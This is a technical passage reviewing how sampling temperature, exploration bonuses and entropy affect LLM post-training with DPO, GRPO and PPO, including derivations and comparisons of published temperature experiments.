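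Suppose a good response has a probability of 0.1%. A developer needs 1,000 samples on average to see it once, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Whether a higher temperature helps depends on what else the model could write. The table treats each response as a single choice and gives the average number of samples needed in two cases. In the first, an ordinary response has the remaining 99.9%. In the second, the ordinary response has 90%, and 99,000 junk responses split the remaining 9.9% equally.

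| Training temperature | One ordinary rival | Ordinary rival and junk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 101 | 1,084 |
| 2.0 | 33 | 3,162 |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 makes the search ten times shorter without the junk responses, but longer with them. At a temperature of 2, about 99% of the samples are junk. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ would restore most of the benefit here, but only because the good response happens to rank second.

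A small KL coefficient makes coverage more important, because it lets a response dominate the optimal policy however rare it was under the reference model. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this for a problem with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference model on which online DPO can still be at least an eighth of a reward point below the optimum after $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, with a probability that does not shrink with $\beta$. That is about 134,000 comparisons at $\beta = 0.01$ and 36 billion at 0.005, but only six at 0.05, which is too few for the theorem to matter in practice. The result is also a worst case, because they choose the reference model to make the good response hard to find.

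The KL penalty also supports an argument for the opposite view, that sampling greedily is enough. "Greedy" here means drawing from the best model according to the current reward estimate, with no exploration bonus. It does not mean a temperature of zero. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimum lies between 1 and $e^{R/\beta}$, and so

$$e^{-R/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;\le\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

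This holds for the optimum under any reward estimate in that range, even a wrong one. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, every response keeps at least 37% of its reference probability, so the run keeps collecting data that would correct a mistake. The guaranteed share falls to one in 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to $e^{-100}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. Greedy sampling is therefore safe when $\beta$ is large compared with the reward range and the reference model already covers the good responses. The values of $\beta$ that Slocum and colleagues call typical, 0.01 to 0.1, offer much less protection.

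### Optimistic bonuses

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes online DPO in two ways. Each round compares a response from the current model with one from the reference model, and the loss gains an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha \sum_i \ln \pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the responses drawn from the reference model so far. Minimising this term takes probability away from text that the reference model already writes and leaves more for everything else.

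The term is a form of optimism, a standard principle in reinforcement learning: act on the most favourable estimate that still fits the data. The solution of the training objective gives

$$\beta \ln \pi(\tilde y) = \beta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y) + r(\tilde y) - \beta \ln Z,$$

and $\beta \ln Z$ is the highest score that any model can reach on the objective. Lowering the average of $\ln \pi(\tilde y)$ therefore raises this best score relative to the average reward of the reference model's responses. Among reward estimates that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours one in which something much better than the reference model's usual output exists. Either the estimate is right and the reward is high, or the next comparisons correct it.

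After $n$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms of $n$, XPO is within

$$(V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C \ln |\Pi|}{n}}$$

of the optimum with high probability. Here $R$ is the reward range, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $V/\beta$ limits how far any candidate's log-probabilities can be from the reference model's. The coverability $C$ describes how well one fixed source of data could cover every candidate. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, because a coin flip gives each response a probability of one half. XPO therefore avoids the factor of $e^{1/(8\beta)}$ that defeats online DPO.

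The guarantee requires that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that one of the candidates is the true optimum. It also requires solving the minimisation exactly in every round, which no one can ensure for a language model. Xie and colleagues expect this minimisation to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when the bonus matters most.

### Choosing a better opponent

The remaining factor of $e^{2R}$ comes from the comparisons themselves. A response that leads its opponent by 5 points wins 99.3% of the time, and one that leads the same opponent by 6 wins 99.8%. Telling the two apart with 5% error in each direction takes roughly 2,600 comparisons. For leads of 0 and 1, the win rates are 50% and 73%, and about 45 comparisons are enough.

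Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, conclude that the second response in each pair should come from a model of similar quality to the one being trained, because the trained model soon beats a fixed reference model almost every time. Their method, SE-POPO, uses the same opponent to supply the second response for many rounds, then replaces it with the model trained in those rounds. SE-POPO's bonus rewards a high predicted win rate against the current opponent, whereas XPO's bonus rewards a high predicted reward. Each replacement improves the opponent by at least a constant amount until it is good enough for comparisons to be informative, and about $R$ replacements suffice.

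The number of comparisons then grows as $R^7$. For XPO it grows as $e^{4R}$, since the error above falls with the square root of $n$. Doubling the reward range from 5 to 10 multiplies the first number by 128 and the second by about 485 million, although neither bound has usable constants. The main theorem assumes that win rates are a linear function of known features of the two responses, that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, and that $\beta$ shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The last condition practically removes the KL penalty, so the guarantee would be less reassuring if the labels came from a flawed reward model.

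The two papers disagree about whether one of the two responses should come from the reference model. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both from the current model can stop exploration when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses. Chen and colleagues tested both options with iterative DPO. After two rounds, both versions beat the starting model about 87% of the time. After three, the win rate was 91.2% with both responses from the current model and 89.4% with one from the reference model. This fits their argument that a model eventually learns little from comparisons with a weak opponent, here the reference model, but the gap is small.

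### What an exploration bonus has to do

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that earlier bonuses, as formulated in theory, do not produce optimism. These bonuses train the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to maximise the best achievable score, $\beta \ln Z$. But adding 5 to every reward for a prompt raises $\beta \ln Z$ by 5 without changing any predicted preference or the resulting policy. Li and colleagues prove that such a bonus has no effect on the policy under the standard KL penalty. Under several other penalties, it pushes the policy most strongly towards responses that the reference model already writes often.

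The criticism applies more to the formulas than to the code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the terms XPO and similar methods implement do favour rare responses. XPO's term averages over responses from the reference model, which fixes the zero point of the reward and so rules out adding a constant to it.

Their own requirement is that a bonus should push a response's probability up more strongly the less often past models have sampled it. For a bonus $B$, the current model $\pi$ and the mixture of past samplers $\pi_s$, this means

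$$\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \pi_s(y)\,\partial \pi(y)} < 0.$$

The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is a family of terms that meet this condition. One version penalises the average probability that the trained model gives to responses from the reference model. The guarantee covers only the direction in which the bonus pushes the model, and doesn't limit the number of comparisons a run needs. In practice, Li and colleagues use the reference model in place of the past samplers, so a response that was rare at the start keeps its bonus even after hundreds of comparisons have shown it to be bad.

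The measured gains over plain iterative DPO are small. The table gives win rates on held-out prompts after three rounds, judged by a preference or reward model. Where a paper tests several versions, the table gives a range.

| Experiment | DPO | XPO | Method proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 73.1% | 72.4% | 74.3–75.0% |
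| Li and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |

In their own test, Xie and colleagues found that XPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 27.3 to 29.4. They caution that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, more than almost every gap in the table. Chen and colleagues also found that XPO and SE-POPO produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's. They attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the log-probability of sampled responses and can do so by favouring longer ones.

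A test with verifiable rewards gave a clearer result. Li and colleagues removed every mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts at a temperature of 0.6, leaving about 12,000 that it rarely solved. After training on these problems, DPO averaged 56.9% at pass@16 across three benchmarks, while the GEB versions averaged 61.9% to 62.8%. This fits the theory, which predicts larger gains when good responses are hard to find, but the checker may also have helped because it has fewer errors to exploit than a reward model.

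### How the sampler affects the speed of DPO

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze how many gradient steps DPO needs when labels are unlimited, rather than coverage. They assume a separate parameter for every possible response, exact gradients, and rewards between 0 and 1. They measure error as the gap between the true reward difference of two responses and the difference the model implies.

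If pairs come uniformly from all responses, the error after $n$ steps is at most $0.588^n$. Shi and colleagues compare this with a mixed sampler, which adds pairs that match a response with a high implied reward against one with a low implied reward. Its error is at most $0.611^{2^n - 1}$. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. They also give an example with three responses in which uniform sampling shrinks the error by at best a roughly constant factor per step.

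The mixed sampler works by sampling lopsided pairs, in which one response is the clear favourite, more often. These pairs give weaker gradients, and the extra sampling offsets this so that a single learning rate suits every pair. With exact gradients, the small step size is the only drawback of a lopsided pair. Chen and colleagues advise avoiding such pairs because they assume a limited number of labels, and a lopsided pair then also carries little information. Rewards between 0 and 1 also keep every win rate at or below 73%, so no pair is very lopsided for the mixed sampler. When Shi and colleagues add noise to the gradients, they can still bound the mixed sampler's error, but they neither bound the error of uniform sampling nor prove that it does worse.

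Sampling uniformly from all possible strings is infeasible, so the practical version starts from the current model. Alongside ordinary pairs, it draws pairs in which one response has probability proportional to $\pi_\theta^{3/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}$ and the other has probability proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1/2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$. It approximates these distributions by mixing the logits of the current and reference models. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. Each figure below is an average over three seeds.

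| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

These are win rates against the reference model on two test sets. Most of the improvement comes from using the current model at all. The mixed sampler adds 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on the other, where the standard deviation across its seeds is 1.7.

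None of these theorems compares training temperatures. Three of the methods add a term to the loss, and Shi and colleagues use temperature only to relate their idealised sampler to ordinary generation, assuming a value of $2\beta$. A good bonus depends on which responses the run has already explored, whereas a higher temperature flattens the probabilities for every choice, including those that the data have settled and those where the alternatives are poor. The theorems show that exploration can be worthwhile, but they do not show that raising the temperature produces the right kind of exploration.

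### When the training and loss temperatures differ

The effect of temperature on the updates themselves follows from a short calculation. Take a response of one token. The trainer samples token $i$ with probability $q_i$, at training temperature $T$, but computes the loss with $p_i$, at a temperature of 1. With reward $r_i$ and baseline $b$, the average policy-gradient update to the logit of token $i$ is

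$$g_i = q_i(r_i - b) - p_i(\bar r - b), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j q_j r_j.$$

If the baseline is the mean reward $\bar r$, the second part is zero and $g_i = q_i(r_i - \bar r)$. The true gradient of the expected reward at temperature $T$ is $\frac{1}{T}\, q_i(r_i - \bar r)$. The mismatch therefore only multiplies the update by $T$, much like changing the learning rate.

This result requires the baseline. Without one, if every response earns a reward of 1, the update is $q_i - p_i$, so sampling at a low temperature would sharpen the model even though no response earns more than another.

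Longer responses bring the problem back. At a given prefix, meaning the text written so far, let $Q_i$ be the expected reward if the next token is $i$ and the sampler writes the rest. Let $V$ be the average of $Q_i$ over the sampler's choices. The update at this prefix is

$$q_i(Q_i - V) + (q_i - p_i)(V - b).$$

The first part is again the correct gradient times $T$, and the second is a bias. RLOO and GRPO use one baseline for the whole response, while $V$ changes from prefix to prefix, so $V - b$ is rarely zero.

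Take the tokens A, B and C from the earlier example, with logits 2, 1 and 0 and a training temperature of 1.5. Suppose a prefix leads to success 80% of the time, whichever token comes next, and the group average is 50%. The update should be zero, but it is −0.031 for A, +0.013 for B and +0.017 for C, which flattens the distribution. After a prefix that succeeds 20% of the time, the signs reverse and the distribution sharpens. Training temperatures below 1 reverse both effects.

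Computing the loss at the training temperature removes the bias, because $p$ and $q$ are then equal. An accurate value model in PPO also removes it by setting the baseline to $V$ at every prefix.

### Importance ratios, KL estimates and truncation

The token ratio in PPO and GRPO starts at 1 if the trainer computes both the new and old probabilities at a temperature of 1, so it doesn't correct the mismatch. If the old probability is instead the one the sampler recorded at 1.5, the ratio starts at $p_i/q_i$, which is 1.18 for A and 0.61 for C. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, C starts outside the band, so PPO blocks updates that would make C less likely but allows those that would make it more likely.

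Multiplying the unclipped ratios over a whole response would correct the mismatch exactly but would make the updates very noisy. Over 20 such tokens, the weight would be about 28 for a response made only of A and 0.00005 for one made only of C.

Estimates of the KL penalty can even change sign. In the earlier example, training sharpens the choice between A, B and C as much as a temperature of 0.5 would, and the true divergence is 0.12 nats. A trainer that samples at a temperature of 1.5 but averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities at a temperature of 1 gets −0.04, so the penalty becomes a small reward. Many GRPO implementations use a different estimator, $\rho - \ln \rho - 1$ with $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is never negative. In this example it gives 0.25, about twice the true value.

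Truncation causes an error that reweighting cannot repair, because the sampler never produces the removed tokens. For a removed token, $q_i$ is zero, so the update above reduces to $-p_i(V - b)$. The token becomes less likely after good prefixes and more likely after bad ones, even though it never appears in a response. If top-k sampling with $k = 2$ removes C at a temperature of 1, the update to its logit after the 80% prefix is −0.027. But truncation also keeps junk out of the training data, so a developer has to weigh this bias against sample quality.

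### Which policy the training improves

Matching the two temperatures removes the bias, but the run then optimises the model as sampled at $T$, which may behave differently at the evaluation temperature. Suppose the ideal odds between two one-token answers are 4 to 1, and training at temperature $T$ reaches them exactly. The logits then differ by $T \ln 4$, so at an evaluation temperature of 1 the odds are $4^T$ to 1.

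A model trained at 1.5 would therefore have odds of 8 to 1, and one trained at 0.5 would have odds of 2 to 1. In this idealised case, training at the higher temperature leaves the model less diverse when it is sampled at a temperature of 1. Comparing training temperatures at one fixed evaluation temperature mixes this rescaling with any effect of better exploration.

### Why entropy falls during training

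Policy-gradient training tends to lower entropy because it usually rewards tokens that were already likely. For a single choice, a small change $\Delta z_i$ in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\ln p_i + H)\,\Delta z_i.$$

The bracket is positive for tokens that are more likely than a typical sample and negative for the rest, so raising the logits of likely tokens lowers entropy. In the three-token example, with learning rate $\eta$, rewarding only A changes entropy by about $-0.094\eta$ in the first step. Rewarding only C raises entropy by $0.025\eta$ in the first step, but entropy falls again once C becomes the most likely token. Just after supervised training, a model's most confident choices are right more often than not, so rewarding correct answers usually lowers entropy.

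Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, derive the expected logit update for GRPO on tasks with verifiable rewards. With a mean baseline and without dividing by the standard deviation, it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_i] = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

The update to a token is proportional to its probability, so a rare token's probability barely changes even if that token is the best one. In an example with three actions, one is common and earns some reward, another is rare and earns more, and the third earns nothing. At first, the common action gains probability while the rare one's probability stays almost the same. Once the common action dominates, the average reward approaches that action's reward, and each sample of the rare action then raises its probability at the common one's expense. Longer training can therefore recover the better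 action, as long as the sampler still produces it occasionally.

Yao and colleagues plot the same simulation at training temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 20. They cite earlier work in recommending a higher temperature for more varied training responses, but give no figures for its effect in the simulation. We can use the formula to predict the first step. Suppose the three actions have rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 0.70, 0.01 and 0.29. The table leaves out the learning rate and the factor $1/T$, which slow both updates equally.

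| Training temperature | Chance of sampling the best action | Update to the common action | Update to the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.084 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.010 | 0.154 |

The best action starts to gain faster than the common one at a temperature somewhere between 2 and 5. But this example has only three actions, which makes high temperatures look far better than they would in a language model. If a model's most likely token has a logit 20 higher than each of 50,000 others, sampling picks it 99.99% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 0.005% of the time at 20.

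The update rule also suggests that learning only from responses with below-average rewards could preserve entropy without changing the temperature. When training penalises a sampled token, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts towards alternatives that were already likely. Yao and colleagues tested this in a modified version of GRPO, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics at a temperature of 1 with a very small entropy bonus, weighted at 0.0001. Ordinary GRPO nearly halved the entropy per token on the AMC 2023 competition problems despite the bonus, while the modified version kept it close to its original level. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder competition, the modified version solved 66.7% within 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for both ordinary GRPO and the untrained model.

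The same experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows why entropy per token can mislead. On the AMC problems, GRPO lowered entropy per token by only about 3% but lowered the entropy of the final answers by more than a third.

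## Experiments that compare fixed training temperatures

There are theoretical reasons both to raise the training temperature and to keep it low, so only experiments can settle the choice. The simplest experiment is to train copies of one model at several constant temperatures and change nothing else. Most of the experiments below use verifiable rewards. Two use DPO on preferences, and one trains a model to judge responses as human raters do.

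### Three temperatures on one reasoning model

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and coding solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They then ran reinforcement learning with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a rule-based checker for the reward and no KL penalty. Each batch had 128 problems with 8 or 16 rollouts each, and the trainer took one gradient step before generating new rollouts.

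The table gives the approximate entropy per token at the start and end of training, and accuracy after the second training stage, which allowed responses of about 16,000 tokens. LiveCodeBench (LCB) is a programming benchmark. All scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem on AIME and 8 on LCB, at an evaluation temperature of 0.6.

| Training temperature | Entropy, start | Entropy, end | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LCB v5 | LCB v6 |
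|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 62.0 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | below 0.2 | 64.6 | 52.4 | 50.1 | 45.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the model gained 2.4 points at a training temperature of 0.6, 5.2 at 0.85 and 4.1 at 1.0. The evidence that 0.6 is the worst of the three is stronger than the evidence that 0.85 is better than 1.0. Scores at 0.85 and 1.0 differ by 2.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, but that includes only the random variation in sampling answers from a finished model. Scores could vary more between training runs at the same temperature.

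Surprisingly, entropy rose in the run at 0.85 and fell by almost half in the run at 1.0, which therefore ended with the less varied sampler. Early in training, rewards were 3–4% lower at 1.0 than at 0.85, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this pushed the model back towards its safest choices. A possible mechanism follows from the entropy formula given earlier. A hotter sampler draws more unlikely tokens, many of which spoil the answer, and penalising an unlikely token lowers entropy just as rewarding a likely one does.

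As further support, Liu and colleagues point out that the untrained model also scores worst on the benchmarks at an evaluation temperature of 1.0. However, the differences are small, with averages over the four benchmarks of 50.8 at 0.6, 50.3 at 0.85 and 49.7 at 1.0.

### The 0.3 rule

After several trials, Liu and colleagues settled on a rule of thumb: choose the training temperature so that the "temperature-adjusted entropy" stays around 0.3. The name suggests the entropy of the distribution that the sampler actually draws from. To compute it, a trainer divides the logits by the training temperature at every generated token $t$, takes the entropy of the resulting probabilities $p^{(T)}_{t,i}$, and averages over all $N$ tokens in the rollouts:

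$$H_T = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_i p^{(T)}_{t,i}\,\ln p^{(T)}_{t,i}.$$

The starting entropies fit this reading. All three runs start from the same supervised model, so their starting entropies would have been similar if computed at a temperature of 1, but the measured values range from 0.15 to 0.40.

An average entropy of 0.3 nats per token is low. A model would have this average if it were certain about 64% of its tokens and faced the earlier choice between A, B and C on the other 36%, at a temperature of 1.

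An entropy target should transfer between models better than a raw temperature because models differ in how sharp their distributions are. Suppose one model has logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a second has logits of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first model's entropy is 0.83 nats and the second's is 0.44. The second model needs a temperature of 2 to sample from the same distribution as the first does at 1. Matching the first model's entropy therefore preserves the amount of exploration, which would fall sharply if a developer reused its temperature. Finding the temperature that gives a target entropy takes little compute, because it needs only a few batches of rollouts at different temperatures and no training. For the AceReason model, interpolating between the starting entropies puts an entropy of 0.3 at a temperature of about 0.9, which lies between two of the settings that Liu and colleagues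 compared.

The published runs only weakly support the rule. If entropy changed at a steady rate, it averaged about 0.32 in the run at 0.85 and 0.31 in the run at 1.0. These averages are too close to explain why one run did better. The starting value or the direction of change might explain it, but three runs on one model aren't enough to separate their effects from that of the temperature itself. The figure of 0.3 also comes from long mathematical reasoning, which contains many predictable tokens, so a good value for short stories could be quite different.

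### Early and late in a long run

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from another NVIDIA team, describes much longer training on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and covered mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and, later, instruction-following tasks that a program can check. The team used GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and a clipping band that lets rare tokens gain probability faster. They divided training into eight consecutive runs and compared different temperatures in both the first and the seventh.

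In the first run, a training temperature of 0.6 made training unstable, and both the average reward and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell sharply. At 1.2, the reward started lower because the trainer measures it on rollouts at the training temperature, and hotter rollouts contain more mistakes. The reward then rose steadily and overtook that of the run at 0.6.

By the seventh run, the model was much stronger, and the team had doubled the number of rollouts per prompt to 32. The higher temperature again gave better reward growth and more stable validation scores than the lower ones, contrary to the common intuition that a strong model should explore less and concentrate on what already works. The team presents both comparisons as curves, describes the late settings only as "high" and "lower", and warns that the result may depend on the model.

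The late comparison is evidence against cooling the sampler late in a run that began hot, but it does not show how a model trained at a moderate temperature from the start would have done. The standard training temperature was 1.2, so by the seventh run the weights had adapted to hot sampling. Lowering the temperature at that point also suddenly lowers the entropy of the rollouts.

*Scaling Up RL* also reports that a high temperature only delays entropy collapse, because entropy keeps falling throughout training. But entropy rose in the AceReason run at temperature 0.85. The cause of this difference is unclear, because the AceReason team took one gradient step per batch and the *Scaling Up RL* team took four, and the models, clipping rules and training data also differed.

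The two teams favour different temperatures, 0.85 and 1.2. The 0.3 rule could explain the difference if the smaller model started with a more concentrated output distribution and so needed a higher temperature to reach the same entropy. Checking this would require the smaller model's starting entropy at each temperature, but the comparison focuses on reward and AIME accuracy.

### Accuracy against coverage

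Accuracy on a single attempt can hide a loss of variety. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) measures both with a stronger design, running PPO five times at each of five temperatures (0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5). The tasks are two grid puzzles with verifiable rewards. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in FrozenLake the player crosses the ice without falling through a hole. Coverage is the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in many attempts, and the "tax" is the coverage a model loses as training makes it more accurate.

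No fixed temperature improved both accuracy and coverage. On Sokoban, higher temperatures tended to raise pass@1 but also increased the tax. On FrozenLake, every temperature above 1.0 lowered pass@128 and increased the tax. Only a temperature of 0.5 clearly reduced the tax there, but it had the lowest pass@1.

These results fit the rescaling effect described earlier, which leaves a model trained at a high sampling temperature less varied when it is evaluated at a lower one. If all the trained models were evaluated at the same temperature, rescaling alone could produce much of this pattern. The results would be surprising if a higher temperature only increased exploration, which should protect variety.

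### Training a judge

*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge responses instead of writing them. The judge, built on Qwen3-8B, reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. It trains on about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference in which human annotators clearly preferred one response. For each pair, the judge writes four critiques of the preferred response and four of the rejected one. A critique of the preferred response earns a reward of 1 if its score exceeds the rejected response's average score by a set margin, and −1 otherwise. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected response. GRPO then updates the judge. Because a fixed rule computes the reward from the human preferences, there is no separate reward model for the judge to exploit.

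The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks of response pairs with known winners.

| Training temperature | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1 | 62.0 | 67.6 |
| 0.3 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| 0.7 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 72.5 |
| 1.0 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| 1.5 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Training helped at every temperature, and the choice of temperature changed the average by at most 1.9 points. By comparison, cutting the critiques per response from four to two lowered it by 2.4 points. Song and colleagues conclude that the method is fairly robust to temperature. They argue that results were weaker at low temperatures because the samples were so similar that GRPO had little to compare. At a temperature of 1.5, the average reward started below zero but rose quickly, which they interpret as strong but noisy exploration.

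The evidence that a temperature of 1.0 is better than 1.5 is weak. The two settings differ by 1.6 points on JudgeBench, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs, so the gap is about six pairs, and each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. On RM-Bench, which has 4,000 samples, they differ by 0.1 points. The 1.9-point deficit at 0.3 on RM-Bench is more credible, though Song and colleagues report one result per temperature and no spread across seeds.

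### Higher temperature or different plans

Raising the temperature makes individual tokens less predictable, but the responses may still follow the same plan. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, compared varying the temperature with asking a model directly for different plans. They used 1,833 programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved at most twice in 64 attempts, and gave the model four attempts per problem at temperatures from 0.1 to 2.5. Averaged over three seeds, the model solved 42 problems at least once at their default temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5, and 34 at 2.5, where the output degraded.

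The alternative methods have the model come up with several approaches and then write a solution for each. In Verbalized Sampling (VS), the model lists the approaches with estimated probabilities. In GROOT, it draws up a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and which data structure to use, and picks different paths through the tree. With the same four attempts, GROOT solved 155 problems. Gurung and colleagues estimate that plain sampling at temperature 1.5 would need about 26 attempts to match this. Their estimate is too high because it assumes that solved problems increase in proportion to attempts. A power curve through the measured counts at 4 and 64 attempts gives about 16.

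The sweep measures only data collection. Gurung and colleagues also used rejection sampling with a verifiable reward to train models on data collected by plain sampling at two temperatures, 0.85 and 1.5. The table shows the average pass@64 on hard problems from two other programming benchmarks, over three training seeds.

| Source of training data | Temperature | Attempts per problem | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
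| None (starting model) | – | – | 5.2 |
| Plain sampling | 0.85 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Plain sampling | 0.85 | 64 | 6.5 |
| Plain sampling | 1.5 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Plain sampling | 1.5 | 64 | 7.9 |
| GROOT | 0.85 | 4 | 15.5 |
| VS | 0.85 | 4 | 17.5 |

Raising the temperature helped more than making 16 times as many attempts, but asking for different plans helped far more than either. Some of that advantage could come from having more correct solutions, since GROOT supplied 220 training examples and plain sampling at a temperature of 0.85 supplied only 44. To test this, Gurung and colleagues also trained on incorrect solutions alone. Pass@64 was still higher with GROOT (12.8) and VS (14.8) than with any of the plain-sampling data, so the value of the varied plans doesn't depend on the answers being right.

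The benefit of the higher temperature was less reliable after reinforcement learning. Among the models first trained on four plain samples per problem, the one trained on data sampled at temperature 1.5 reached a pass@64 of 10.2, and the one trained on data sampled at 0.85 reached 10.9. With eight samples per problem, the scores were 12.3 for temperature 1.5 and 8.3 for 0.85. Starting reinforcement learning from the original model gave 11.4.

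A second task has no right answers. The model plans roughly the next 200 words of a novel, and the plan is scored by how much it helps a frozen language model predict the real text. With 16 plans per passage, plain sampling at temperature 0.85 produced at least one plan that improved prediction by 5% or more for 1,921 of 6,295 passages. At 1.5 it did so for 5,326, almost as many as GROOT at the same temperature (5,366). However, after training with plain samples from 1.5, the model achieved a 10% improvement within 16 attempts on 10.1% of test passages, compared with 12.4% after training with GROOT plans from 0.85. Training with GROOT plans from 1.5 gave 14.0%, so a higher temperature and GROOT can complement each other.

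### Sweeps with learned preferences

There is little evidence on learned preferences. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) compared training temperatures over three rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma2-2b-it and Mistral-7B-it, and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2. For Gemma, the final model improved as the training temperature was lowered to about 0.9. Lower temperatures make the rejected response more similar to the preferred one, and the model learns more from a close comparison. Below 0.9, the two responses became so similar that training deteriorated. The threshold varied between models, which is another reason not to copy a temperature from one model to another.

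The other sweep is in *InCo-DPO* (2025), where a stronger model writes the first few tokens of a response and the model in training completes it. Temperature barely changed the average reward of the responses, but it affected how useful the pairs were. At low temperatures, the rewards in a pair were too close together and the model underfitted. At high temperatures, the responses contained more tokens that the current model would rarely choose, so the data were less on-policy. *InCo-DPO* uses 0.6 by default, well below the threshold for Gemma, though the two methods build their pairs differently.

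None of the experiments described here compares constant temperatures in standard RLHF, where PPO or GRPO trains a model against a learned reward model. This is a serious gap because sampling at a high temperature may find responses that the reward model overrates, a risk that is much smaller when a checker grades the responses. A direct test would keep the reward model fixed, vary only the temperature, and have an independent judge score the results. Until someone runs such a test, recommending a temperature such as 0.85 or 1.2 for RLHF means extrapolating from mathematics and code.

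### Why the best temperature is hard to isolate

Most of these comparisons give one result per temperature, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The AceReason scores also come from the second of several training stages, and the lead at a temperature of 0.85 might have shrunk in later stages. In the same work, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between two supervised models on AIME 2024 from 6.6 points to 1.6.

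Temperature also changes the effective speed of learning. When an update widens the gap between two tokens' logits, the log-odds of sampling one over the other change by the increase divided by the temperature, so the same update changes them twice as much at 0.6 as at 1.2. *Scaling Up RL* lists a single constant learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the instability at 0.6 might partly reflect a learning rate that was too high for that temperature. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each temperature.

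The effect of starting entropy is harder to separate from that of temperature, because the two rise and fall together on a single model. Testing two starting models of different sharpness would separate them. If both models did best at the same starting entropy but at different temperatures, that would support the 0.3 rule.

The evaluation temperature can also favour one training temperature over another through the same rescaling effect. Suppose each model chooses between two one-token answers and has odds of 4 to 1 for the right one at its own training temperature. At an evaluation temperature of 0.6, the odds are 4 to 1 for a model trained at 0.6, but about 7 to 1 for one trained at 0.85, 10 to 1 for one trained at 1.0 and 16 to 1 for one trained at 1.2. This could partly explain why training at 0.6 did poorly in both NVIDIA studies, which test their models at that temperature, but it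 can't explain why 0.85 beat 1.0.

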